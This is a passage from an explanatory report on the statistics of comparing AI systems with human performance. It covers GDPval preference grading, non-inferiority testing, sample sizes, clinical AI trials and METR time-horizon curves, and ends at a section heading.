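Much professional work, such as a legal memo or a sales presentation, has no single correct answer and no obvious way to be marked as a success or a failure. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) therefore asks experts which of two pieces of work they prefer. It covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, engineering and real estate. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks and their own finished work. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, so these professionals are probably better than the typical member of their occupation.

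For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with an AI model's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. If the two are equally good overall, the experts should prefer each about half the time. The human bar is therefore a 50% share of preferences, whether professionals do the task well 99% or 25% of the time.

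Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the study, produced work that the experts rated better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. This is slightly further from parity than it looks, because it includes ties. If a share $t$ of comparisons are ties and the two sides win equally often, the share of wins and ties together is

$$\frac{1+t}{2},$$

which is more than 50%. With 10% ties, for example, parity would mean a score of 55%. Claude lost 52.4% of the comparisons outright, so it fell short of the professionals however many ties there were.

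The experts often disagreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues count two graders as agreeing fully if they reach the same verdict, half if one calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and not at all if they pick opposite winners. By this measure, average agreement was 70.8%. Two people who tossed coins to pick a winner would agree 50% of the time. An automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate the experts averaged 65.7% agreement with them.

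Disagreement on this scale pulls every result towards 50%. To see how much, ignore ties and suppose that one piece of work really is better and that each grader recognises it with probability $r$. Two graders then agree with probability $r^2+(1-r)^2$, which equals 0.71 when $r$ is about 0.82. Now take an AI system whose work is better than the professional's on only 30% of tasks. It would win

$$0.82 \times 0.3 + 0.18 \times 0.7 \approx 0.37$$

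of the comparisons, and so look closer to parity than it is. Some of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste, in which case there is no true winner to recognise. The graders may also have guessed which work came from an AI model. Patwardhan and colleagues mention that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Graders can prefer an AI system's work to a professional's more often than not even when the AI system has a lower success rate. Suppose a professional's reports are free of serious errors 95% of the time and an AI system's 80% of the time. Graders always prefer a sound report to a faulty one, but when both are sound, they choose the AI system's 65% of the time because it looks better. The AI system then wins about 54% of the comparisons and passes the 50% bar, although its reports contain serious errors four times as often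 as the professional's.

The results show a hint of this. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first overall and did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked lower even though it was more accurate, which includes following instructions and getting calculations right. A client who needs correct numbers might reasonably have chosen GPT-5.

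## Testing whether a system matches the human success rate

Every human success rate in the previous section is an estimate. The graduate students' 78% on WebArena, for example, could reflect a true rate from about 72% to 84%, by the usual formula for sampling error. An AI system's success rate is uncertain for the same reason. Testing a system against people therefore means estimating the difference between two uncertain rates, whereas a fixed bar of 80% has no error. *STREAM (ChemBio)* accordingly calls for developers to report the statistical uncertainty of the human baseline as well as the human score.

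### The uncertainty in a difference

Suppose people succeed in 30 of 50 attempts (60%) and an AI system succeeds in 33 of 50 (66%). If all the attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{AI}}(1-p_{\text{AI}})}{n_{\text{AI}}}+\frac{p_{\text{H}}(1-p_{\text{H}})}{n_{\text{H}}}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.66\times0.34}{50}+\frac{0.6\times0.4}{50}}\approx0.096,$$

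where $n_{\text{AI}}$ and $n_{\text{H}}$ are the numbers of attempts. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference. Over many repeats of the trial, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference.

| Bar | What the testers estimate | Result | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 50% | AI success rate | 66% | 53% to 79% | Pass |
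| Fixed, 80% | AI success rate | 66% | 53% to 79% | Fail |
| Human rate | AI rate minus human rate | +6 points | −13 to +25 points | Undecided |

Fifty attempts are enough to show that this system succeeds more than 50% and (just) less than 80% of the time, but not whether it does better or worse than people. Its success rate could be 25 percentage points higher than theirs or 13 points lower.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

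By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if its 95% interval excludes zero. The interval in the example includes zero, so a report could truthfully state that the system and the people showed no significant difference. Many readers would take this to mean that the two perform equally well.

A smaller trial shows why that is a mistake. If people succeed in 6 of 10 attempts and an AI system in 3 of 10, the system has half their success rate, but the interval for the difference runs from about −72 to +12 percentage points, so the difference is still not significant. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that shrunken models perform as well as the originals, notes that no difference is detectable if the evaluation is small enough. Accepting a non-significant difference as a match would therefore give developers an incentive to run fewer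 trials.

Medical researchers have a better method for showing that a new treatment is nearly as good as an existing one. In a non-inferiority test, they first choose a margin $\delta$, the largest shortfall they will accept. The new treatment passes only if the whole interval lies above $-\delta$. For an AI system and people, the condition is

$$(p_{\text{AI}}-p_{\text{H}})-1.96\,\mathrm{SE}>-\delta.$$

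With a margin of 10 points, the system in the first example fails because its interval reaches −13. The trial could not rule out a shortfall of more than 10 points, but it did not show that the system is worse than people. A small trial now makes passing harder, which gives developers a reason to collect more data.

With a margin of 15 points, the same system would pass. Testers who choose the margin after seeing the results can therefore choose whether the system passes. For this reason, researchers generally agree that testers must set the margin in advance, as *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) explains.

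Two success rates can also count as matching when the difference between them is statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026) tested whether AI models solve puzzles equally well in English and Korean, allowing a margin of 10 points in either direction. A task-by-task test detected a difference between the languages for four of the twelve models, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, and all twelve models passed the test for equal performance.

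### How large a shortfall to accept

There is no standard margin, and 10 points can be far too generous. With enough attempts, the form-filling system in the opening example would pass a test with a 10-point margin while spoiling five times as many forms as people do. When people rarely fail, it makes more sense to base the margin on how many extra failures would be acceptable. If the office could tolerate five more bad forms per 1,000, the margin should be half a percentage point.

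Another approach is to base the margin on how much people differ from each other. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a language model can replace one member of a panel of human annotators without reducing the panel's agreement too much. It allows a larger drop on tasks where the human annotators disagree more. This seems reasonable for matters of taste, but careless annotators also disagree more, so a badly run human trial would widen the margin and make the model's test easier.

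### How many attempts a test needs

Suppose the AI system and the people both have a true success rate of $p$. Testers want an 80% chance of confirming the match (this is the test's power) and at most a 2.5% chance of passing a system whose true shortfall equals the margin. The number of independent attempts they need on each side is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}.$$

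For a true rate of 60% and a margin of 10 points, this gives 377.

| Margin | Attempts per side, true rate 60% | Attempts per side, true rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 168 | 63 |
| 10 points | 377 | 142 |
| 5 points | 1,507 | 566 |

Halving the margin from 10 points to 5 quadruples the number of attempts needed. If each human attempt took three hours at TasteVal's salary of $119 an hour, the 377 attempts for a 10-point margin would cost about $135,000, and the 1,507 for a 5-point margin would cost about $538,000. Extra AI attempts can replace some of the human ones. If the AI system made so many attempts that its success rate was known almost exactly, 189 human attempts would be enough for the 10-point margin. More AI attempts could not reduce that number further, because the human rate would still be uncertain.

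*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends doing this calculation before any comparison with a baseline, and thinking hard about whether to run a trial that is too small. Small human trials can still be useful if researchers are candid about their limits. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* compared AI models with a panel of five physicians on 90 questions, and presents the physicians' results as context for the questions' difficulty, not as a test of whether the models matched them.

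### Choosing embryos for IVF

*Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) reports a full non-inferiority trial of an AI system at 14 fertility clinics in Australia and Europe. In IVF, embryologists fertilise eggs in a laboratory and choose an embryo to transfer to the patient. The trial compared embryologists' choices, based on the embryos' appearance, with those of iDAScore, a program that scores embryos from time-lapse images. Success meant a pregnancy with a fetal heartbeat after the first transfer, and the non-inferiority margin was five percentage points. The researchers randomly assigned 1,066 women to two equal groups, and neither the women nor their doctors knew which method had chosen the embryo.

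The success rate was 48.2% with the embryologists' choices (257 of 533 women) and 46.5% with iDAScore's (248 of 533). The difference was −1.7 points, with a 95% interval from −7.7 to +4.3. iDAScore failed the test because the interval extends below −5, although the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.62). The trial did not show iDAScore to be inferior, but a true shortfall of seven points would be consistent with the data. A later review, *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026*, goes further than the data support when it says that the AI group "was not inferior either".

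Illingworth and colleagues expected a pregnancy rate of 35.4% in the embryologists' group, and they note that the much higher actual rate weakened the test. But their assumption that iDAScore would do at least five points better than the embryologists seems to have mattered more. An expected advantage works like extra margin in the sample-size formula, so they calculated that they needed only 494 women per group for 90% power. At the actual pregnancy rate, the same assumption would have required about 524 per group, and they had 533. If iDAScore is only as good as the embryologists, the trial needed about 2,100 per group. The researchers estimate that a new trial would need around 7,800 women in total if the true difference is −1.7 points, which they call impractical.

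Vitrolife makes the incubators used in the trial. It paid for the trial, and its employees helped design the trial and write the report. Independent organisations collected and analysed the data.

The average also doesn't show where any difference arose. In the iDAScore group, the program and the embryologist picked the same embryo for 344 of 523 women, so the choice of method could affect the result only for the other third. An overall gap of 1.7 points would mean a gap of about five points among those women. iDAScore also did slightly better than the embryologists when clinics transferred fresh embryos (48.1% against 44.5%) but much worse with frozen ones (49.5% against 61.3%). The researchers caution that this contrast could be due to chance.

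### A trial that passed

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) reported a clearer result. For each of 3,495 heart scans, either an AI system or a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist) estimated the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. A cardiologist then corrected the estimate without knowing its source. Cardiologists changed 16.8% of the AI estimates and 27.2% of the sonographers' estimates by more than five percentage points. The difference was −10.4 points (interval −13.2 to −7.7), so the AI system easily met the five-point margin and did significantly better than the sonographers.

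When planning the trial, the researchers had expected cardiologists to make large changes to only 8% of the sonographers' estimates. The human rate assumed for the embryo trial was also wrong by a wide margin. These errors are a good reason to measure people and AI in the same trial instead of taking the human rate from earlier records.

### What a 50% success rate can mean

An average success rate doesn't show how the successes are spread across tasks. A system with a 50% success rate might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the others, or it might have a 50% chance of solving each task.

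The two systems would be useful in different ways. If correct answers are easy to recognise, three attempts at each task would raise the success rate of the system with an even chance at every task to 87.5%, but the system that always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest would stay at 50% however often it tried. But if a manager can tell in advance which tasks the second system can do, they can give it only those tasks and rely on the results. They would have to check everything the first system produced.

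METR describes a real case between these extremes. GPT-5's 50% time horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

"Every time" usually means six out of six, since METR's standard procedure is six runs per task. A model that solves a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of succeeding on all six runs, so the model may be less reliable on some of the tasks in the top third than its results suggest.

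Testers cannot easily produce the same breakdown for people, because a person who has tried a task remembers it, whereas an AI system can start each attempt afresh. Testers therefore have to give the task to several people. If half of them succeed, the result doesn't show whether each person had an even chance or whether half knew how to do the task and the others did not.

### Comparing people and AI task by task

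An AI system can match the human success rate while solving different tasks. If people and the system each solve 60 of 100 tasks, they might solve the same 60 or have only 20 in common. With only 20 in common, an office that replaced its staff with the system would lose the ability to do 40 tasks that its staff can do now.

Testers can detect this by giving people and the AI system the same tasks and pairing their results on each task. Suppose that in the first example, each side attempted the same 50 tasks once, with these results.

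| | AI system succeeds | AI system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Person succeeds | 26 | 4 |
| Person fails | 7 | 13 |

The totals are still 30 and 33. But on 39 of the tasks, the person and the system had the same result, so the whole difference comes from the other 11. If $b$ is the number of tasks that only the AI system solved, $c$ the number that only the person solved, $n$ the number of tasks and $d=(b-c)/n$ the difference in success rates, the standard error is

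$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/n-d^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{11/50-0.06^2}{50}}\approx0.066.$$

The interval is now about −7 to +19 points, so the system passes at the 10-point margin, which it failed before. If it had solved three fewer of the tasks that the person failed, the two would have tied at 30 each and the system would have narrowly failed.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of AI tests, recommends pairing wherever practicable. When the same tasks are hard for people and the AI system, an unusually difficult set of tasks lowers both scores and leaves the difference much the same. Miller expects some overlap in which questions are hard even for unrelated AI models. The overlap between people and AI systems may be smaller, which would reduce the benefit of pairing.

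The 11 tasks are still weak evidence about whether the AI system is better than people. *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of AI systems on real patient cases, happened to produce the same seven-to-four split. Its best system passed 8 of 32 cases and its worst passed 5. Their results differed on 11 cases, with the best system doing better on seven and the worst on four. If two systems are equally good, a split at least that uneven will occur 55% of the time.

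### Related tasks and repeated attempts

The sample sizes above assume that every attempt is independent, but test designers often write groups of related tasks. If five tasks involve the same database, a system that cannot use it will probably fail all five, and those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller calculated that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score, so the test was only about as informative as one with 1,000 independent questions.

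METR has this problem too, because its roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. To calculate margins of error, it recomputes a model's time horizon many times, each time drawing a random selection of families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at each task. The intervals often run from half the estimate to double it, and they do not account for noise in the human working times.

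Repeating the same tasks averages out random variation in the system's performance on each task, but not the effect of chance on which tasks are in the test. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, a second attempt at each task reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Testers who need 377 independent attempts therefore cannot get them by running a system 38 times on each of ten tasks.

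Relying on a single run is also risky. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing AI test results, the same model's score can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two different models.

On the human side, attempts by the same person are related. If each person makes $m$ attempts and $\rho$ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 for no more similar than different people's to 1 for identical, then $n$ attempts are worth about

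$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If 40 people make 10 attempts each and $\rho$ is 0.1, their 400 attempts are worth about 211. In the Microsoft diagnosis study, treating all 764 diagnoses as independent would give a margin of error of about three points. That is too small for a claim about doctors in general, because only 21 doctors made the diagnoses and the best of them was right twice as often as the average. The AI system's lead was far too large for this to matter there, but it could easily reverse a close result.

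*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares a language model with each human annotator separately instead of with their average. It uses a paired test for each comparison and accepts the model as a replacement if it wins at least half of the comparisons. This prevents a few very weak annotators from lowering the standard. However, each annotator must label enough items for a separate test, which requires a lot of annotator time when each task takes hours.

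### The same number of tries

Extra tries help an AI system in the same way that pooling answers helps people, and they can reverse the verdict. Suppose people succeed 60% of the time with one try at each task, and an AI system succeeds 35% of the time. If the testers give the system three independent tries and count a task as solved if any of them works, its score rises to

$$1-0.65^3\approx73\%.$$

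The system now appears to beat people by 13 points, although it is 25 points worse on a single try.

Testers can give the AI system more attempts than each person, provided they average the results. If the system succeeds in four of eight attempts at a task, its success rate is 50%, which can be compared fairly with results from one attempt per person. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify the figure they use to summarize human performance if it is neither an average nor the same measure they used for the model.

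The form of the answers can also affect whether a system passes. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a ChatGPT model with two intensive care specialists at predicting a complication of bleeding around the brain. The model gave numerical probabilities, while the doctors chose from four risk categories. The model passed a non-inferiority test in all three phases of the illness studied. When the researchers converted its probabilities to those categories, the model no longer passed in the first phase.

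## Comparing people and AI systems as tasks get longer

People and AI systems both fail more often as tasks get longer, but their success rates fall at different speeds. A system can therefore succeed more often than people at one-hour tasks and less often at ten-hour tasks. A non-inferiority test can miss this because it produces a single result for a set of tasks. To find the task length at which people and the system are equally successful, testers can fit a curve of success rate against task length for each and see where the curves cross.

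### Fitting a time horizon

METR's time horizon comes from a curve of this kind. Kwa and colleagues relate an AI model's success on each task to the task's length, measured in skilled human working time. They then fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* writes the curve in a form equivalent to METR's. The predicted success rate on a task of $d$ minutes is

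$$p(d)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta\log_2 d),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The intercept $\alpha$ sets the success rate on one-minute tasks, where $\log_2 d = 0$. The slope $\beta$ is negative and sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) by $e^{\beta}$. METR picks the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make each model's observed results most likely. It weights each task from a family of $n$ similar tasks by $1/\sqrt{n}$ so that large families do not dominate.

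The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%. Because $\sigma(0)=0.5$, this happens when $\alpha+\beta\log_2 d=0$, so

$$H_{50}=2^{-\alpha/\beta}.$$

For the 80% horizon, the expression inside $\sigma$ must equal $\ln 4\approx1.386$, which gives $H_{80}=2^{(1.386-\alpha)/\beta}$.

METR estimated $\alpha=4.1$ and $\beta=-0.58$ for GPT-5. With these rounded values, the formulas give about 134 minutes at 50% and 26 minutes at 80%. The unrounded values give 137 minutes at 50%. These numbers describe the length of the tasks, not how long GPT-5 works on them. METR reports that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

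### Where the curves cross

The post proposes treating people the same way. METR's human results give $\alpha_{\text{H}}=2.55$ and $\beta_{\text{H}}=-0.39$, which imply a 50% horizon of 98 minutes (93 with the rounded values). This is the roughly 1.5-hour figure that Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low. The same formula gives the baseliners an 80% horizon of only about 8 minutes.

GPT-5 therefore beats the baseliners at both fixed rates. But each doubling of task length cuts GPT-5's odds of success by 44% and people's by only 32%, so people must overtake it eventually. Setting the two curves equal gives the human-relative time horizon:

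$$H_{\text{rel}}=2^{(\alpha_{\text{H}}-\alpha)/(\beta-\beta_{\text{H}})}.$$

For GPT-5, the exponent is $(2.55-4.1)/(-0.58+0.39)\approx8.16$, and $2^{8.16}$ is about 286 minutes. The post gives 269 minutes, or about four and a half hours, from the unrounded values.

GPT-5's human-relative horizon is almost twice its 50% horizon because baseliners so often fail long tasks. At the task length where their success rates cross, GPT-5 and the baseliners each succeed only about 35% of the time. GPT-5 will probably fail a three-hour task, but a baseliner is slightly more likely to fail it.

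### If people are better than METR's data suggest

METR's pay scheme may make the human curve fall too quickly. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore replaces the 22% success rate that the curve predicts on 16-hour tasks with 50% or 80%, by changing the curve's slope but not its intercept.

For 50% at 16 hours (960 minutes), the human slope would have to be $-2.55/\log_2 960\approx-0.257$. GPT-5's crossing is then

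$$2^{(2.55-4.1)/(-0.58+0.257)}\approx28\text{ minutes}.$$

The human-relative horizon has fallen from four and a half hours to less than half an hour, even though GPT-5 has not changed. Its 50% horizon is still 137 minutes, because the formula for it does not use human success rates.

| Task length | GPT-5 | People, METR's data | People, if 50% at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 74% | 82% |
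| 1 hour | 66% | 56% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| 16 hours | 16% | 21% | 50% |

(The table uses the rounded values, which is why people score 21% at 16 hours instead of 22%.)

The last column shows the effect of keeping the intercept the same, which fixes people's success rate on one-minute tasks. A higher rate at 16 hours then raises the rate at every length in between, including from 56% to 74% on one-hour tasks. Better pay might instead matter mainly on long tasks, where baseliners had the most to gain by quitting. If their success rate stayed at 56% on one-hour tasks and fell only to 50% at 16 hours, GPT-5's crossing would be about 106 minutes. Estimates of the human-relative horizon can therefore differ almost fourfold even when they assume the same success rate on 16-hour tasks.

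The logistic curve may describe short tasks badly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then increased steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A crossing at 28 minutes is at the edge of the flat region, so it deserves less trust than the formula's precision suggests.

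### A horizon of 444 billion minutes

The results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 show how badly the crossing formula can behave.

| Bar | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 50% | 2 h 17 min | 4 h 49 min |
| Fixed, 80% | 26 min | 27 min |
| METR's baseliners | 4 h 29 min | 444 billion minutes |
| People, if 50% at 16 hours | about 28 min | 35.9 min |

The two models have almost the same time horizon at an 80% success rate, but Opus 4.5's is about twice as long at 50%. Measured against the baseliners, Opus 4.5's horizon is more than 800,000 years.

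The result is so large because the denominator, $\beta-\beta_{\text{H}}$, is close to zero. Opus 4.5's slope was about −0.40 and people's about −0.38, so the two curves are nearly parallel, while their intercepts differ by about 0.77. Dividing 0.77 by 0.02 gives an exponent of nearly 39, and $2^{38.7}$ minutes is about 444 billion minutes. If the slopes differed by 0.03 instead, the curves would cross at a task length of about a century, and with a difference of 0.04, at little more than a year. If Opus 4.5's slope were as shallow as people's, the curves would never cross.

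According to the post, the 444 billion figure should not be taken literally. At that length, both curves predict about four successes in a million attempts. The result does support the more modest claim that Opus 4.5 beat the baseliners, under this pay scheme, on tasks of all the lengths METR could test. Between 15 minutes and 16 hours, its fitted success rate is roughly 11 to 16 percentage points above theirs.

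If people succeed at half of 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.5 matches them only on tasks of up to 35.9 minutes. This puts it behind OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which matches them up to 39.4 minutes. Against the measured human curve, Opus 4.5 leads, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max matches people up to 440 minutes. Opus 4.5 has a shallower slope but a lower intercept, so which model is closer to human level depends on how well people perform.

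There is another reason to distrust results that depend on small differences in slope. METR tested several kinds of curve by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting each model's results on it. The predictions were best when all the AI models shared a single slope, which suggests that the measured slopes used in the crossing formula differ between models largely because of noise.

A few failures on easy tasks can also flatten a model's whole curve. When METR counted every Opus 4.6 attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, but its curve was steeper. If the human curve is shallower, a steeper model curve tends to cross it sooner, so a model could get a shorter human-relative horizon by making fewer mistakes on easy tasks.

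### Forecasting when AI passes people at every length

The post also uses crossings to forecast progress. Up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon. If both trends continued, the human-relative horizon would reach one month in December 2026, and the 50% horizon would reach it in November 2030.

An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so under it AI systems would never overtake people at every length. The post prefers a hyperbolic trend,

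$$H_{\text{rel}}(t)=\frac{A}{(t_c-t)^m},$$

which becomes infinite on the date $t_c$. This is less strange than it sounds. An infinite human-relative horizon only means that the curves no longer cross, which happens as soon as an AI system with a higher intercept has a slope as shallow as people's.

| Human success rate on 16-hour tasks | Forecast date for passing people at every length |
|---|---|
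| 22% (METR's fitted curve) | 2 September 2026 |
| 50% | 28 December 2026 |
| 80% | 16 April 2027 |

The dates span less than eight months, even though the human success rate greatly affects any one model's crossing. Much of this stability comes from assuming that the trend speeds up sharply near the end.

A statistical comparison that penalises extra parameters gave the hyperbola 99% of the weight for the human-relative horizon, but only 45% for the 50% horizon. The result leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and, according to the post, is quite sensitive to which models it includes. Extrapolating the slopes directly would put the crossover around 2029, with wide margins of error.

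One reader objected that the slopes had shown no steady trend. A shallower slope means a larger ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, and that ratio was 5.5 for GPT-4, 4.4 for o3 and 5.2 for GPT-5, before jumping to 10.6 for Opus 4.5. The post's author replied that a regression on OpenAI's models found a statistically significant trend (p ≈ 0.04) but agreed that it was noisy. The objection seems right about the forecast, because a single model with an unusual slope is weak evidence that horizons will soon become infinite.

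Daniel Kokotajlo of the forecasting group AI Futures saw a draft of the post's argument and published a short note with a similar crossover idea before the post came out. The group's *AI 2027* scenario had assumed that METR's fixed-rate horizons would grow faster than exponentially and become infinite within a finite time. According to the post, that assumption is poorly supported for fixed rates but more plausible for the human-relative horizon.

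### Why METR uses fixed rates

METR does not use people's success rates as the threshold, mainly because it does not trust the rates it measured. Kwa and colleagues also caution against comparing the human and AI time horizons directly. With a fixed success rate as the threshold, METR needs only the times people take to complete tasks, and a model does not look better when weak human baseliners fail.

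METR also has a practical reason for preferring 50% to a much higher rate. To measure a horizon at a given success rate, testers need many tasks on which the model succeeds at about that rate. METR explains that at 99% these tasks would have to be very short, which makes human times hard to measure reliably, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Using 80% instead of 50% has made little difference to the trend. In the original study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for the 50% horizons.

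The post's reply is that 50% has no known connection to what people can do. This matters most for claims about "human level". Kwa and colleagues note that an AI system that could do everything experts can do with at least a 50% success rate would have an infinite 50% horizon. But if experts' success rates also fall as tasks get longer, a system could match them at every length and still have a finite 50% horizon, so anyone waiting for an infinite one would recognize human-level performance too late.

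Much of this disagreement is about what a very long task is. People can probably complete months of straightforward work quite reliably, since they can do it one step at a time, but they would do much worse on a month-long task such as proving a difficult theorem. Under METR's definition, 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. This rules out the easiest kind of long task but doesn't establish how hard the remaining ones are. For tasks much longer than those METR has tested, neither side knows what success rate to expect from people.

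The human bar has one advantage that the post does not claim for it. If METR's task lengths were all too short by the same factor, the 50% horizons and the crossing would also be too short by that factor, but the AI system and the people would still draw level on the same tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises AI models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors don't change the speed of progress much either, since doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

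### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Suppose an AI system has the same chance of going wrong in each minute's worth of human work, and one failure ruins the task. Its success rate then halves every time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, much like a radioactive substance decaying:

$$p(d)=2^{-d/H_{50}}.$$

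The 50% horizon is the system's half-life. If the horizon is two hours, the system succeeds at 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise.

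METR's human results did not fit a constant failure rate. Starting from a 50% success rate at 1.5 hours, a constant rate predicts about 6% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord suggested that people might be better at noticing and fixing their earlier mistakes. If so, an AI system with the same 50% horizon as people would still be much worse at long tasks, and a fixed success threshold would not show the difference.

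He also pointed out a less interesting explanation, which is that the human curve combines people of different abilities, and the weaker ones rarely succeed at longer tasks. Suppose half of the baseliners have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of 8 hours. Their average success rate is 50% at 1.5 hours and 18% at 12 hours, close to the human results, even though each person's failure rate stays constant during a task. To tell the two explanations apart, testers would need many attempts by each person at tasks of different lengths.

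Gus Hamilton later fitted a more general curve, the Weibull, in which the failure rate can change as a task goes on:

$$p(d)=2^{-(d/H_{50})^K}.$$

This is Ord's original model when $K=1$, and the failure rate falls over time when $K$ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.4 for people. Ord accepted that this was evidence against a constant failure rate, but the gap between people and AI remained. If both have the same 50% horizon, these values imply that people succeed on about 20% of tasks eight times as long, and the AI system on about 9%. On tasks an eighth as long, the AI system does better, succeeding about 82% of the time compared with 74% for people.

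The task length at which Opus 4.5's success curve crosses people's depends heavily on the type of curve. In the logistic fit, its slope was almost the same as people's, but Ord reports that its Weibull $K$ was similar to other AI models'. With $K=0.6$ for Opus 4.5 and 0.4 for people, and the same 50% horizons as before, the Weibull curves cross at about 42 hours, compared with 444 billion minutes (7.4 billion hours) for the logistic curves. METR found that the two types of curve predict hidden results about equally well, so we can't tell from the data which crossing point is closer to the truth. With either type of curve, Opus 4.5 was ahead of the baseliners on tasks of up to 16 hours.

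### Horizons longer than the tests

These calculations use METR's first set of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, its estimate of the 50% horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Opus 4.5. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

After the correction, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes. On the old human curve, people succeed at about 24% of 12-hour tasks, so Opus 4.6 is far ahead of METR's baseliners. Compared with people who succeed at half of 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.6 has a human-relative horizon of about seven and a half hours under the crossing formula, up from 36 minutes for Opus 4.5. The size of this jump is very uncertain because the human curve and the AI results now come from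 different sets of tasks, and the slopes are as unreliable as before. But the jump suggests that Opus 4.6 was much closer than Opus 4.5 to well-motivated professionals.

On 8 May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of the tasks takes people more than 30 hours, and few come close. Because there are so few long tasks, the far end of a strong model's curve depends heavily on the shape METR assumes. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

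METR has since tried to extend the range. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. The models were weaker on work that calls for judgement. In one test, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

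To measure a fixed-rate horizon, METR needs only an estimate of how long a task would take people, because it can run the AI model and count its successes. A human-relative horizon also requires knowing how often people fail. METR paid its baseliners for at most eight hours per task, and there is very little evidence of how reliable skilled people are on longer tasks. Claims that an AI system matches them on tasks lasting several days therefore depend on extrapolating human performance as well as the AI system's.

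Better evidence would be expensive. Testers need about 96 independent attempts to measure a human success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. If each attempt took 40 hours at TasteVal's salary of $119 an hour, the attempts would cost about $457,000 and would measure the human success rate at only one task length.

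## How the choice of bar moves a system between published levels

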